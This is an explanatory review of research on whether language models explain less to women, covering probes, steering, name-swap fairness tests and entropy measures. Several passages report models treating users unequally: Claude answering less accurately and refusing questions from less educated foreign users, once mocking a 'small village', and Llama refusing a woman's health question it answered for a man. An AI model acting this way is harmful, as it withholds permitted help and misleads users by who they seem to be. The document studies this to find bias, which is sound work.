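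Studies of shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together, provide little evidence either way. *Genders of patients and clinicians and their effect on shared decision making* pooled individual patients' data from several trials and found almost no differences between combinations of male and female doctors and patients, but the sample was too small to rule out modest ones. Some doctors believe that they or their colleagues speak differently to women. One physician who answered a recent survey of cardiology departments, *From evidence to action*, described communication with men as more direct and with women as "more cautious and nuanced". Others thought gender should make no difference.

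### Written instructions for women and for men

Most of these conversations took place in private, and a language model's training data would rarely include anything like them. How-to guides are closer to what a model is trained on because they are public, and some name their audience in the title. *A Diachronic Analysis of Human and Model Predictions on Audience Gender* (Fanton, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) took 1,202 guides for women or for men from wikiHow, a website that anyone can edit, and compared an early version of each with a later one.

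Fanton and colleagues trained small language models to tell from the text which audience a guide was for. The best scores were 86% on early versions of the guides and 87% on later ones, on a measure that gives equal weight to both audiences. The words that most influenced the models for women's guides included "skirt", "mascara" and "lipstick" in the early versions, and "pretty" and "pink" in the later ones. For men's guides, "gentleman" and "nerd" became influential in the later versions. The researchers conclude that the models relied more on stereotyped words after the guides had been revised, though they decided for themselves which words were stereotyped.

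Much of this success probably comes from topic. A guide to make-up is easy to recognise as written for women, whatever the quality of its explanations. On short passages, half for women and half for men, the models scored only 53% to 69%, and the worst of them did little better than guessing. Both the models and 84 human raters guessed "women" too often.

The study does not measure whether guides for women contain fewer reasons, so it cannot show an explanation gap. In one of its examples, though, an edit added a reason. An early guide for men dismissed the idea that two or three pairs of shoes were enough as "nice but WRONG!" The later version explained that with so few pairs, all of them would soon look worn. Testing whether women's guides explain less would require comparing guides on the same task for the two audiences and counting the reasons in each.

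### Why people might treat women differently

Four explanations come up repeatedly: people want to protect women, think they know less, worry about seeming prejudiced, or respond to real differences in what women ask for.

The belief that women know less can lead to more explanation or to worse advice, depending on what the adviser wants. A helpful adviser would explain more to someone who seems to know little. An adviser on commission might take advantage of that person instead. Bhattacharya and colleagues express this as a condition for how far an adviser will let the quality of advice slip:

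m′(q) × θ = C′(q)

Here q measures how poor the advice is. The left side is the extra commission from making the advice slightly worse, m′(q), multiplied by the chance θ that the client stays. The right side is the extra harm to the adviser, such as a penalty or a bad conscience. An adviser who thinks women are less likely to notice poor advice will assign them a higher θ and so give them worse advice. The belief has some basis in Hong Kong, where men scored higher on average than women in a 2018 test of financial knowledge.

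The model predicts a gap at planners, whose clients tend to know little, but none at securities firms, where the researchers assume that male and female clients are about equally knowledgeable. If advisers simply disliked advising women, there should be a gap at both. The results match the model's prediction, but not decisively. The gap in risky recommendations was about 20 percentage points larger at planners than at securities firms, with a margin of error of about 22 points, based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors.

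For career advice, Gallen and Wasserman favour protectiveness. They describe the value V of sending a message M, from the professional's point of view, as

V = α[γU(M) + (1 − γ)Ũ(M)] + (1 − α)S(M) − C(M)

U is what the student wants, and Ũ is what the professional thinks the student ought to want. S covers the professional's own goals, such as recruiting more women, and C is the effort of writing. The weight α is how much the professional cares about the student's welfare. If γ is 1, the professional defers entirely to the student's wishes. The advice becomes more paternalistic as γ falls below 1.

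In a survey designed to estimate what drives professionals, more than 2,500 US graduates planned a fifteen-minute talk about a job with very long hours with an applicant named either "Emily" or "Ethan". They planned to spend 14% more time discussing hours than they thought the applicant wanted, which suggests that they were not simply deferring to the applicant. But they planned to discuss hours for almost the same time with Emily (2.34 minutes) as with Ethan (2.37 minutes), so the survey did not reproduce the gap in the field experiment. A gap appeared only when the applicant did not want children (2.41 minutes for Emily and 2.19 for Ethan).

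Participants also adjusted their plans to Ethan's preferences but not to Emily's. This may not be paternalism towards women, because the preferences differed. Participants learned that applicants like Ethan ranked the topic among their top three and that applicants like Emily ranked it among their bottom three, so they may have been willing to say more about punishing hours on request but unwilling to say less to anyone. Their written reasons are better evidence for protectiveness. About a third gave different reasons for raising the subject with young women and with young men, and 41% of that group mentioned family for women, compared with 18% for men.

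Fear of seeming prejudiced fits the feedback studies better. After analysing the music reviews, Sheppard and colleagues ran a two-part study with 486 participants, and they link inflated feedback for women to social pressure on evaluators not to appear prejudiced. INSEAD Knowledge's *Why Managers are Kinder to Women in Workplace Reviews* instead attributes the kindness to managers thinking of women as warmer. Both explanations could be true. A study could distinguish them by testing whether the kindness persists when evaluators are anonymous, since anonymity should reduce the fear but leave the stereotype in place. Neither explains the career advice very well. A professional worried about seeming sexist would have good reason not to raise family life with a woman who had not asked about it.

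Differences between what women and men ask for cannot explain the results of the career experiment, where the messages were identical, and are unlikely to explain much in Hong Kong, where everyone followed a script. They are a serious possible explanation for the results from the recorded consultations. Differences in the work being reviewed could have affected the reviews from the technology company and the hospitals.

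### What a model could learn from text

A model can reproduce the results without having any of these motives. If replies to women in its training text mention children or working hours more often, it can learn that association through next-word prediction. The text has to contain both the reply and a sign of the reader's gender. Career forums and advice columns often contain both, because people describe themselves when they ask for help. The extra attention to work/life balance is therefore among the easiest patterns for a model to learn.

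Models may well learn stereotyped topics and examples too, and the how-to guides provide direct evidence that even small models can. They could also plausibly learn to give women warmer feedback, because although most performance reviews are confidential, reviews of books, music and amateur writing are public. Published reviews leave out the critic's private opinion, so a model could learn to praise women more without any sign in the text that the praise was inflated.

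The Hong Kong result is less likely to carry over to language models, because it seems to depend on commissions and unpublished conversations. A model might still learn the underlying belief that women know less about money, and if it is trained to be helpful, it could then explain more to women.

The medical evidence suggests that a model might associate women's symptoms with anxiety, but it gives little reason to expect shorter explanations. The main evidence from adults that answers to women might include fewer causes and mechanisms comes from evaluations of doctors in training, which hospitals do not normally publish online.

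## How a model comes to treat a user as a woman

These habits can affect a chatbot's answers only if something in the conversation suggests that the user is a woman and the model explains things differently as a result. There is good evidence that models infer gender, often from weak cues and sometimes wrongly, but much less evidence that the inference changes how well they explain things or that they treat women as knowing less.

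### Cues to gender

Users can reveal their gender without meaning to. The table lists the main cues and why each can mislead.

| Cue | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Name, typed or stored | "My name is Carolina" | Some names change gender between countries |
| Stated gender | "I'm a woman" | Later topics can outweigh it |
| Grammar | Hindi *karti* rather than *karta* ("does") | Many languages do not mark the speaker's gender |
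| Partner or job | "my husband", "I'm a nurse" | Some men have husbands, and some are nurses |
| Topic | Clothing design | Men design clothes too |
| Writing style | "Maybe we could try this, couldn't we?" | Men also hedge and say "we" |

The cue can come from an earlier conversation. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes assistants that serve one person over many conversations and use a hidden profile built from what they retain. If a woman mentioned her name months ago, it could affect the answer she gets today without any indication on the screen.

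Writing style is the least definite cue. Van Koevering and Field list hedges, tag questions, "we" and adjectives such as "lovely" as more common in women's language, but many women use none of them.

Even a clear cue may make no difference. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to factual errors, included Hindi and German requests in masculine and feminine versions. Results were the same or very similar for both versions across models. The study counted phrases, such as those expressing praise or refutation, so it did not test the depth of explanations.

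### Probes and steering

Researchers can look for an inferred gender in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations to test whether a piece of information can be read from them. Real models have thousands of activations for each word at each layer of processing, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose that a researcher trains a probe on conversations with known users and gets this formula:

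P(woman) = σ(1.5h₁ − 0.5h₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations, and σ converts any number into a probability. If a new conversation produces activations of 2 and 1, the sum in brackets is 2.5 and the probe gives a 92% probability that the user is a woman.

Steering means changing the activations while the model generates its answer, to see how the output changes. The researcher could subtract twice the probe's weights, which turns 2 and 1 into −1 and 2. The sum is now −2.5 and the probability 8%, although the request hasn't changed. If the answer also changes, the probe's direction influences what the model writes to some extent. The probe alone could not show this, because activations can contain information that never affects the output.

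### An early test on Llama 2

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, applied both methods to a 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. They had no collection of conversations with users of known age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to write conversations with imaginary users, including 2,400 for gender. To read the gender, they added "I think the gender of this user is" after the user's last message and trained a probe on the model's activations at that point. The probe identified the gender correctly in 94% of the conversations they had held back for testing.

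Probes trained at the end of the user's message worked better for steering. Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on gender, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated two answers to each, one after steering towards "female" and one after steering towards "male". GPT-4 matched the answers to the right gender for 93% of the questions. Steering could even change factual claims. The model had earlier suggested direct flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it generated an answer claiming there were none.

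Chen and colleagues then displayed the probes' readings on a dashboard beside the chat and invited 19 people to try it. The participants asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the readings of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. These figures combine three attributes, so they do not show that the model misread women's gender in particular. With only 11 women and 8 men, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

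Some participants saw the dashboard's readings reflected in the chatbot's answers. The dashboard classed one man as female, and the chatbot suggested dresses. Three participants found that they got longer and more detailed answers after setting their gender to male, and one of them said the answer for a woman had "a bit less specificity". *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) cites the dashboard study as evidence that models give longer and more detailed answers to users they assume are men. This is weak evidence for that claim, because it comes from three people who knew which setting they had chosen and were looking for differences, but it is a good reason to run a proper paired test.

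The probes' accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on counts of short snippets from the same conversations, without access to the model's activations. It was 92% to 98% accurate on the four attributes, about the same as the probes' 94% to 98%. Chen and colleagues had told the models to make each conversation reflect the user's gender, so a classifier could identify gender from the text alone.

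Garg suggests measuring how much of the remaining room for improvement a probe achieves:

(probe accuracy − text accuracy) / (1 − text accuracy)

In another published study, researchers trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and tested them on a different kind of statement. A classifier that used only the text got 49% right and the probes got up to 97%, so the probes achieved up to (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the possible improvement over the text classifier. The text classifier for the user's gender was already so accurate that probes had almost no room to improve on it. Chen and colleagues point out that their probes became more accurate in later layers, which suggests that the probes detected more than the raw text. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. The steering results are better evidence that Llama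 2 had one.

### When the topic contradicts the user

Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 conversations from templates to avoid role-played users. The simulated user either stated a demographic group at the start ("Hello, I am a …") or gave no personal information. The user then made six rounds of requests about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some neutral and some stereotypical of a group. The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions so that the probes could not learn the stereotypes.

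When users had not stated a gender, stereotypically female topics made the probes significantly more likely to classify them as female in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, but not in OLMo 2. Even when users had stated their gender, the probes in Llama 3.1 classified it incorrectly up to 38.6% of the time if the topics were stereotypically associated with a different gender.

Asking the models directly rarely revealed these inferences. When users who had given no personal information asked about their own demographics, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers. Indirect questions, such as requests for advice or a story in which gender would matter, revealed more. After topics that clashed with the user's stated gender, Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender in 7.8% to 26.3% more of its answers to these indirect questions.

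Steering corrected some of these errors. When the researchers steered a model towards the group the user had stated, that group became the most likely one in more than 77% of conversations. Steering worked less well when the user had not stated a group, and steering towards "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often in answers to indirect questions.

The 38.6% figure is reliable only if probes trained on introductions still work later in a conversation. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested similar probes on real conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.99 for Llama 3.1 when the user stated the attribute and 0.43 in natural conversations. Two other models showed similar drops. The scores cover 13 attributes, including gender, and use the model's own multiple-choice answers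 about the user as the standard of correctness. Templates are much more uniform than real conversations, so the probes may have worked better for Neplenbroek and colleagues. Llama's exact error rate on gender is still uncertain, but the answers to indirect questions confirm that topics affected at least Gemma.

### Asking models to guess

Asking a model who wrote a question is much simpler. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions, such as "How do I improve my credit score?", that contained no demographic information. They asked each model for the writer's gender, race, income level, location and education. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Larger models were not consistently more cautious than smaller ones.

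Most models that guessed a gender chose male more often. GPT-4.1 Mini labelled 157 of the questions male and 53 female. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one exception, labelling 57 male and 82 female. In their explanations, models tended to associate technical vocabulary and an analytical tone with men, and caring, teaching and planning a trip with women. They usually gave a specific reason for guessing female but often gave none for guessing male. If models make the same associations in ordinary conversations, they may treat a woman who asks a precise question about a null pointer as a man unless something else identifies her.

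The high guessing rates partly reflect the instructions. The prompt listed only "Male" and "Female" and told the model to choose the best option. Panda and colleagues then tried a prompt that prohibited assumptions based on stereotypes and told the model to answer "Unknown" if there were no clear clues. Guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, although some models still guessed education. The new prompt both added an option and discouraged guessing, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. An answer of "Unknown" also doesn't prove that a model has inferred nothing, because the models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested almost never named the gender that their activations suggested.

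Panda and colleagues also examined whether the models' guesses about gender were related to their answers. They had three models answer each question with no gender given, for a man and for a woman, then measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The neutral answer was slightly closer to the answer for the gender the model had guessed. For example, GPT-4.1 Mini guessed that a question about mutual funds came from a man. Its neutral answer and its answer for a man both focused on features such as diversification and professional management, while its answer for a woman included more about saving for life goals.

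This is weak evidence that the guess influenced the answer. A question about software might lead a model both to guess "male" and to write a technical answer, without one causing the other. The differences were also small. For the questions that GPT-4.1 Mini attributed to men, the average distance was 0.93 from the answer for a man and 0.96 from the answer for a woman. On the usual scale, 1 means unrelated, so both distances are surprisingly large for answers to the same question, which makes the result hard to interpret.

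### Whether models assume that women know less

A model could give women less substantive explanations by inferring that a user is a woman and then assuming she is a beginner. That assumption could lead to more explanation or less, as it could with human advisers. *ExPerT* (2026) describes a system that estimates expertise from a user's question and typing behaviour and, for novices, rebuilds the explanation in layers so that each idea prepares the user for the next. Another model might leave out the mechanism because it seems too difficult for a beginner.

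There is good evidence that models can respond badly to users who seem less educated. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions from two tests, SciQ, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, all three models tested (GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B) gave significantly fewer correct answers when the biography described a less educated user than when there was no biography.

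The largest effects came from combining low education with a foreign background. Claude scored 94.8% on the science questions for a highly educated Iranian user and 69.3% for one whose biography differed only in having less education. For the matching American pair, the score fell from 94.1% to 91.7%. Claude also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography. In one refusal, Claude described a question as outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village", although it answered it correctly for other users. Some biographies were caricatures written in broken English or heavy dialect, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the results.

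The researchers also compared results for male and female users by changing only the name in a biography. The table shows the percentage of questions Claude answered correctly, averaged over American, Iranian and Chinese users.

| Biography | Test | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly educated | TruthfulQA | 79.5 | 77.4 |
| Highly educated | SciQ | 94.6 | 93.9 |
| Less educated | TruthfulQA | 74.7 | 72.9 |
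| Less educated | SciQ | 85.6 | 84.8 |

Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that Claude scored significantly lower for women than for men on TruthfulQA at both levels of education, and on SciQ among the less educated. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no consistent gap. Claude's gaps are at most about two percentage points, and each biography had only one man's name and one woman's name, so the particular names could be responsible. Claude may have treated the women as less knowledgeable or responded to something else about their names. The models were instructed to give only one of the answer choices, so the study did not measure the quality of explanations.

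Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, come closest to a direct test of whether models assume that women know less. They recorded the activations of three small open models for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and for others such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". Subtracting the second average from the first gave an expertise direction, e. The expertise score of a new request is how far its activations, h, extend in that direction:

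E = (h · e) / |e|

The score mostly varied as expected. It was higher for adults than for children, for college graduates than for other users in two of the three models, and for people whose job matched the question. Steering a model towards expertise also raised the reading level of its answers, which Fuentes and Mueller measured by averaging the Flesch-Kincaid grade with a score that counts unfamiliar words.

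They then took 2,000 work questions from 20 occupations, added "For reference, I'm a woman" or "I'm a man", and generated five answers to each version. The reading level of the answers did not differ significantly between women and men. The text reports that gender influences the expertise scores, but the caption to the main figure reports no significant differences by gender or race. Some of the gaps that did appear favoured women. In the larger Gemma model, answers to Black and Hispanic women scored higher than answers to other groups, and answers to white men scored considerably lower.

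There is no good evidence that models assume women know less, and the closest test found no consistent sign of it. That test does not rule it out, because the models were small and already old, the answers stopped after about 75 words, and an answer can lose its explanation of causes without becoming easier to read.

### Wrong inferences and unused ones

If a model explained less to users it treated as women, a man with a stereotypically female hobby could wrongly get a less substantive answer, while a woman who wrote like a stereotypical engineer could get a fuller one. Neither would know why, and telling the model their gender might not help, because a stated gender does not always override what the model infers from the topic.

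Errors also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose that a model treats a share a of women and a share b of men as women, and that this inference is the only way gender affects its answers. Let M be the average quality of answers to users it treats as men, and W the average for users it treats as women. Women then get aW + (1 − a)M on average, men get bW + (1 − b)M, and the gap between men and women is

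(a − b) × (M − W)

If the model treats 70% of women and 30% of men as women, a 10-point penalty for users it treats as women produces a gap of only 4 points between women and men. A study of ordinary users could therefore miss a real penalty, while a paired test with the statement "I am a woman" could overstate the penalty most women experience.

A model doesn't necessarily use everything it can infer. Frontier models sometimes form a strong impression of a user and then give the same advice they would give anyone. Steering doesn't settle whether a model uses an inference in practice, because researchers may push the activations further than any real conversation would, and they can change more than they intend. When Holmov and colleagues steered one attribute in Llama 3.1 with their own method, the model's multiple-choice answers about that attribute changed 78% of the time, but its answers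 about other attributes also changed 37% of the time. If steering a model towards "woman" leads to a simpler explanation, it might therefore have changed the user's apparent age or education as well.

A better test would begin with an ordinary cue, such as a name, and measure whether women got explanations with fewer causes and mechanisms. It would then use steering to cancel the inferred gender, while checking that the other attributes stayed the same. If the gap disappeared, the inference would probably be responsible. If it remained, the model would be responding to the cue in some other way, for example by mirroring the user's style.

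## What changes when only the user's name or stated gender changes

In the largest test so far, a user's name made very little difference to ChatGPT's answers. Eloundou and colleagues, whose study OpenAI published in October 2024, found no significant difference in rated quality between GPT-4o mini's answers to users with female-sounding and male-sounding names. But GPT-4o, used as the judge, rated the answer for the female-sounding name simpler in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. Answers for female-sounding names also simplified implementation details more often.

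An average gap that small would hardly affect anyone's understanding of a null pointer. But the average may not describe technical requests well, and the judge may not reliably recognise a simpler explanation. Smaller tests that state the user's gender have not shown a consistent gap either, but most of them could not have detected one of this size.

### Replaying real requests

Eloundou and colleagues resent the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations to the model, each time with a different name stored in the user's profile, so the name did not have to appear in the request. They used common American names that suggest a gender and one of four racial or ethnic groups. The tests covered six models and 66 tasks in nine domains, and drew on millions of requests.

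The researchers did not read the private conversations. They had GPT-4o look for patterns and report only general trends, then checked its judgements against people's on a separate set of public chats.

According to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), accuracy and the rate of made-up statements were consistent across groups. This is good evidence that ChatGPT did not give women more wrong answers because of their names. It is weaker evidence about how substantive its explanations were, since both answers about the crashing C++ program would pass an accuracy test.

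The study mainly measured how often a difference between two answers reflected a harmful stereotype. The rate was around 0.1% overall but reached about 1% in some domains on older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model named in OpenAI's summary, had the highest rate, and reinforcement learning generally reduced such stereotypes. They were most common in long answers to open-ended requests, especially "Write a story". Users with female-sounding names got more stories with female protagonists, a difference that OpenAI says some users might welcome and others might not.

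A low rate of harmful stereotypes does not rule out an explanation gap. An answer to Carolina could leave out why the pointer is null without containing anything that looks like a stereotype.

### Finding differences nobody had listed

The result about simpler language came from a different part of the study, where the researchers used a four-step procedure without deciding beforehand what to look for.

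In the first step, brainstorming, GPT-4o reads batches of answers and suggests features that might be more common in one group's answers, such as simpler language or a warmer tone. It then merges similar suggestions, so that "uses plain words" and "avoids jargon" might become a single feature. In the labelling step, GPT-4o compares many pairs of answers and judges which answer in each pair shows the feature more. Finally, the researchers select the features on which the two groups differ by more than chance would explain.

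This procedure is nearly the opposite of what Abeliuk and colleagues advise, which is to choose the measures in advance. It can find differences that no researcher thought to count, but it is also prone to false alarms. With 40 candidate features and the usual 5% threshold, about two would pass by chance even if names had no effect, so the selection step needs a stricter threshold or a fresh set of answers.

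The procedure selects the features that differ most reliably between the groups, and in GPT-4o mini's answers it found a gap of about two percentage points. A large average difference in some other easily described feature is therefore unlikely, provided that GPT-4o proposed the feature and could recognise it. Causal content is difficult to recognise. A model that reads two fluent answers about a crash may detect that one is plainer but miss that only the other explains why the program crashed.

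### What 52.1% means

Suppose the judge compares 1,000 pairs and splits each tie equally between the woman's answer and the man's. A result of 52.1% then means the woman's answer counts as simpler 521 times and the man's 479 times, a difference of 42.

The number of ties does not change that difference. If 600 of the 1,000 pairs were ties, 300 would count for each side. The woman's answer would be the simpler one in 221 of the remaining pairs and the man's in 179, still a difference of 42. Over about 24 requests, the woman's answer would be the simpler one once more than the man's.

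The result can also be converted into Cohen's d, if one assumes that the simplicity of answers follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups:

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.521) ≈ 0.07

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance along the bell curve. GPT-4's answers for schoolchildren and for graduates differed by a d of about 1.3, which is more than 17 times as large, although that d was for Reading Ease, a slightly different measure.

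If there were no ties, a researcher would need roughly 2,200 pairs to clearly distinguish 52.1% from 50%. With 400 pairs, chance could move the result by nearly five points in either direction. A small study could therefore find no difference, or a modest one in favour of men or women, and still be compatible with OpenAI's result.

### How far to trust the judge

Eloundou and colleagues call the list of differences a proof of concept because GPT-4o agreed only moderately with people about some of the features. On public chats, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.67 for technical terms and 0.48 for simple language, so the two sets of ratings for simple language share only about 23% of their variation (0.48 squared). Technical terms may be easier to judge because a reader can point to them, while the simplicity of language depends partly on the reader.

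GPT-4o was better at judging harmful stereotypes. OpenAI reports that it agreed with human raters on gender more than 90% of the time. But a high agreement rate can overstate a judge's ability when one answer is much more common than the other. If 95 pairs in 100 contained no stereotype, a judge that always answered "none" would agree with a perfect rater 95% of the time.

What an unreliable judge does to the 52.1% depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. Random mistakes make a real gap look smaller. Suppose that one of the two answers is always simpler, that the judge picks the right one with probability c, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with gender. If p is the true share of pairs in which the woman's answer is simpler, the share that the judge reports is

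reported share = 0.5 + (2c − 1) × (p − 0.5)

A judge that is right 75% of the time would make the gap look half its true size, so a reported 52.1% would correspond to a true 54.2%. If it were right only 60% of the time, the true figure would be 60.5%. These accuracies are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the judge's accuracy on this task, but they show that its moderate agreement with people is no reason to treat the gap as smaller than reported.

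Systematic mistakes are a bigger problem because they can create a gap where none exists. If ChatGPT were slightly friendlier to women and GPT-4o, the judge, tended to rate friendlier answers as simpler, it would rate the answers to women as simpler even if the explanations were identical. Hiding the names would not prevent this, because the friendliness is in the answers. Checking for this error would require people who know the subject to compare the causes and mechanisms in a sample of the technical answers, with enough pairs to detect a gap of a few points.

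### Whether the average hides a larger gap

An average over 66 tasks can conceal a good deal. If requests about technology made up a tenth of the sample and no other requests showed any difference, the woman's technology answer would have to be the simpler one in 71% of pairs to produce an overall figure of 52.1%:

0.1 × 71% + 0.9 × 50% = 52.1%

Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. If women got the simpler answer in 58% of pairs for half the requests and in 46.2% for the other half, the average would again be 52.1%.

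Harmful stereotypes were concentrated in particular tasks and domains. The feature "simplifies implementation details" also applies mainly to requests about how to build or fix something. If such requests were a minority, the difference among them may have been larger than the overall figure.

However, OpenAI reports that GPT-4o detected occasional differences in tone, language complexity and detail across all the tasks. This sounds more like a slight general tendency than a large gap in one task. Testing 66 tasks separately at the usual 5% significance threshold would also produce about three apparent gaps by chance, and people would quote the most striking one. To be convincing, a gap would have to reappear in new requests of the same kind.

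The gap in the kinds of requests a user makes matters more to her than the average gap. A woman who uses ChatGPT only for programming would gain nothing from its giving everyone the same travel advice. OpenAI thinks individual users are unlikely to notice the differences. That is surely right if the gap is close to the average for every kind of request, and probably right even if it isn't, because users see only their own answers.

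### Measuring the amount of information

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, tested whether answers for women and men contain different amounts of information, both on average and for individual questions. They collected 434 questions about education, jobs, investment and health posted on Reddit, Quora and the financial site MarketWatch. They made a female and a male version of each question and checked every version by hand. For example, a question about preparing for medical school at 27 became one about preparing "at 27 for a woman".

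They measured information mainly with Shannon entropy, which is high when a text uses many different words about equally often:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

In this formula, p(x) is the share of the text's words that are the word x, and Σ adds up the results for every different word. With logarithms to base 2, a text that repeats one word has an entropy of 0, and a text of four different words has an entropy of 2. Long texts tend to score higher because they contain more different words, so the researchers added two measures of vocabulary that depend less on length. The corrected type-token ratio is t / √(2w), where t is the number of different words and w is the total number of words. The Maas index is (log w − log t) / (log w)², and a lower value means a more varied vocabulary.

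By their definition, a model has a gender entropy bias on a question if the expected amount of information in its answers differs between two versions of the question that mean the same thing, even though the answer should not depend on gender.

None of these measures registers meaning. Compare two invented replies about the crashing program:

| Reply | Words | Different words | Entropy | Corrected type-token ratio |
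|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pointer is null, so reading it crashes the program. | 10 | 9 | 3.12 | 2.01 |
| Run the program again, then check the line that fails. | 10 | 9 | 3.12 | 2.01 |

The first reply gives the cause and the second only gives steps, yet they have the same entropy and the same score on the Maas index. Shuffling the words of either reply would not change its entropy. A difference in entropy therefore shows that two sets of answers use words differently, but sets with equal entropy may still differ in how well they explain. It is also unclear whether Prabhune and colleagues calculated entropy over words, as their text defines it, or over characters, as their published procedure does. Character entropy would be even less informative about content.

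### Averages and individual questions

Prabhune and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and small versions of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1. They first compared all the answers given to women in each subject with all those given to men. Of the 48 comparisons (four subjects, four models and three measures), one was significant. GPT-4 Turbo's answers about education had higher entropy when the user was a woman. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results in 48, so there is no sign of an average gap.

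This null result is weaker than it could have been because the researchers used a statistical test that did not pair answers to the same question. The questions ranged from 5 to 793 words, so the answers will vary for reasons unrelated to gender. Comparing the answers given to a woman and a man who asked the same question would have removed most of that variation and made a small gap easier to detect.

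Prabhune and colleagues then ran every version of every question 50 times, tested each question separately, and this time found differences. The table gives approximate numbers of questions out of 434, calculated from the percentages they report for the four subjects. The last two columns come from a separate comparison in which GPT-4o judged one pair of answers per question.

| Model | Significant difference in entropy | Judge found more information in the man's answer | Judge found more information in the woman's answer |
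|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92 | 229 | 186 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 26 | 226 | 190 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63 | 324 | 104 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 50 | 274 | 160 |

By chance alone, about 22 questions per model would show a significant difference. GPT-4 Turbo had 26, so its answers show little sign of a gender effect even on individual questions. The other three models each had more than twice the number expected by chance. The differences were concentrated in certain subjects, with 34 of Llama 3's 63 in health and 40 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 92 in jobs.

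Prabhune and colleagues report only how many questions had a difference in entropy, so their results do not show which gender got more information. Some of the differences in health answers may be appropriate, because the questions covered problems such as hair loss and an underactive thyroid, where a good answer may well depend on the patient's sex. This is much harder to argue for questions about jobs, where GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers differed in nearly a third of cases.

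### A judge that always saw the man's answer first

The judge's verdicts look more like evidence of a gap. They favoured men in 14 of 16 combinations of model and subject, and for Llama 3, verdicts favouring men were about three times as common as those favouring women. Prabhune and colleagues interpret the pattern as substantial differences on individual questions that often cancel out across a subject.

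However, their method makes the verdicts difficult to trust. They labelled the answers "text1" and "text2" to hide the gender, but their published procedure always puts the man's answer first and doesn't mention reversing the order. Judge models can prefer an answer because of its position, which is why Eloundou and colleagues showed theirs every pair in both orders. The judge's instructions, as printed, also mistakenly give the same condition for choosing either text, which is that the first has more information.

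A fixed preference for the first answer does not easily explain all of these results. If GPT-4o had preferred the first answer by the same amount each time, the results should have been similar for all four models, but it favoured men's answers 324 to 104 for Llama 3 and only 226 to 190 for GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 3 may really have given men more substantive answers, or its two answers may have been harder to tell apart, so that their order influenced the judge more. Judging the same pairs in reverse order would be an easy way to find out.

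A separate weakness of the claim that most questions show a difference is that the study did not measure how often the judge would pick a winner when gender had not changed. The judge chose one answer over the other in 93% to 100% of cases, but two answers to the same question also differ, and a judge told to look for more text, more options or more variety will nearly always find a winner. The study needed to compare two answers to the woman's version, or two to the man's, as a baseline.

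The same caution applies to the paper's most dramatic example, a health question that Llama 3 answered in detail for the man and refused to answer for the woman. With only one pair of responses, the refusal could be an accident of sampling, but it would be a serious failure if it recurred over many runs.

Prabhune and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the model writes a female and a male version of the user's question, answers both, and merges the answers. In their test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the merged answer had higher entropy than both originals for 78% to 90% of questions. But the procedure itself produces most of that increase, because merging two answers usually makes a longer text and the procedure keeps the draft with the highest entropy. It is still unknown whether users would understand more after reading the merged answer.

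### Stated gender in career advice

The clearest cue to a user's gender is a direct statement. In Fuentes and Mueller's test, "I'm a woman" made no significant difference to the reading level of answers from three small models. Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on larger models in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*. They gave GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 thirty requests for career advice, each preceded by a description such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". Each request had eight versions, which combined two ages, two genders and two backgrounds.

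Neither model refused anyone. The researchers counted hedges, words such as "might" and "could", per 100 words of each answer. GPT-4 hedged significantly more with younger men. Llama showed no such pattern in the reported results, but the emotional tone of its answers varied more between groups. If hedging suggests that a model is being less direct, GPT-4's difference was the opposite of what you would expect from a bias against women.

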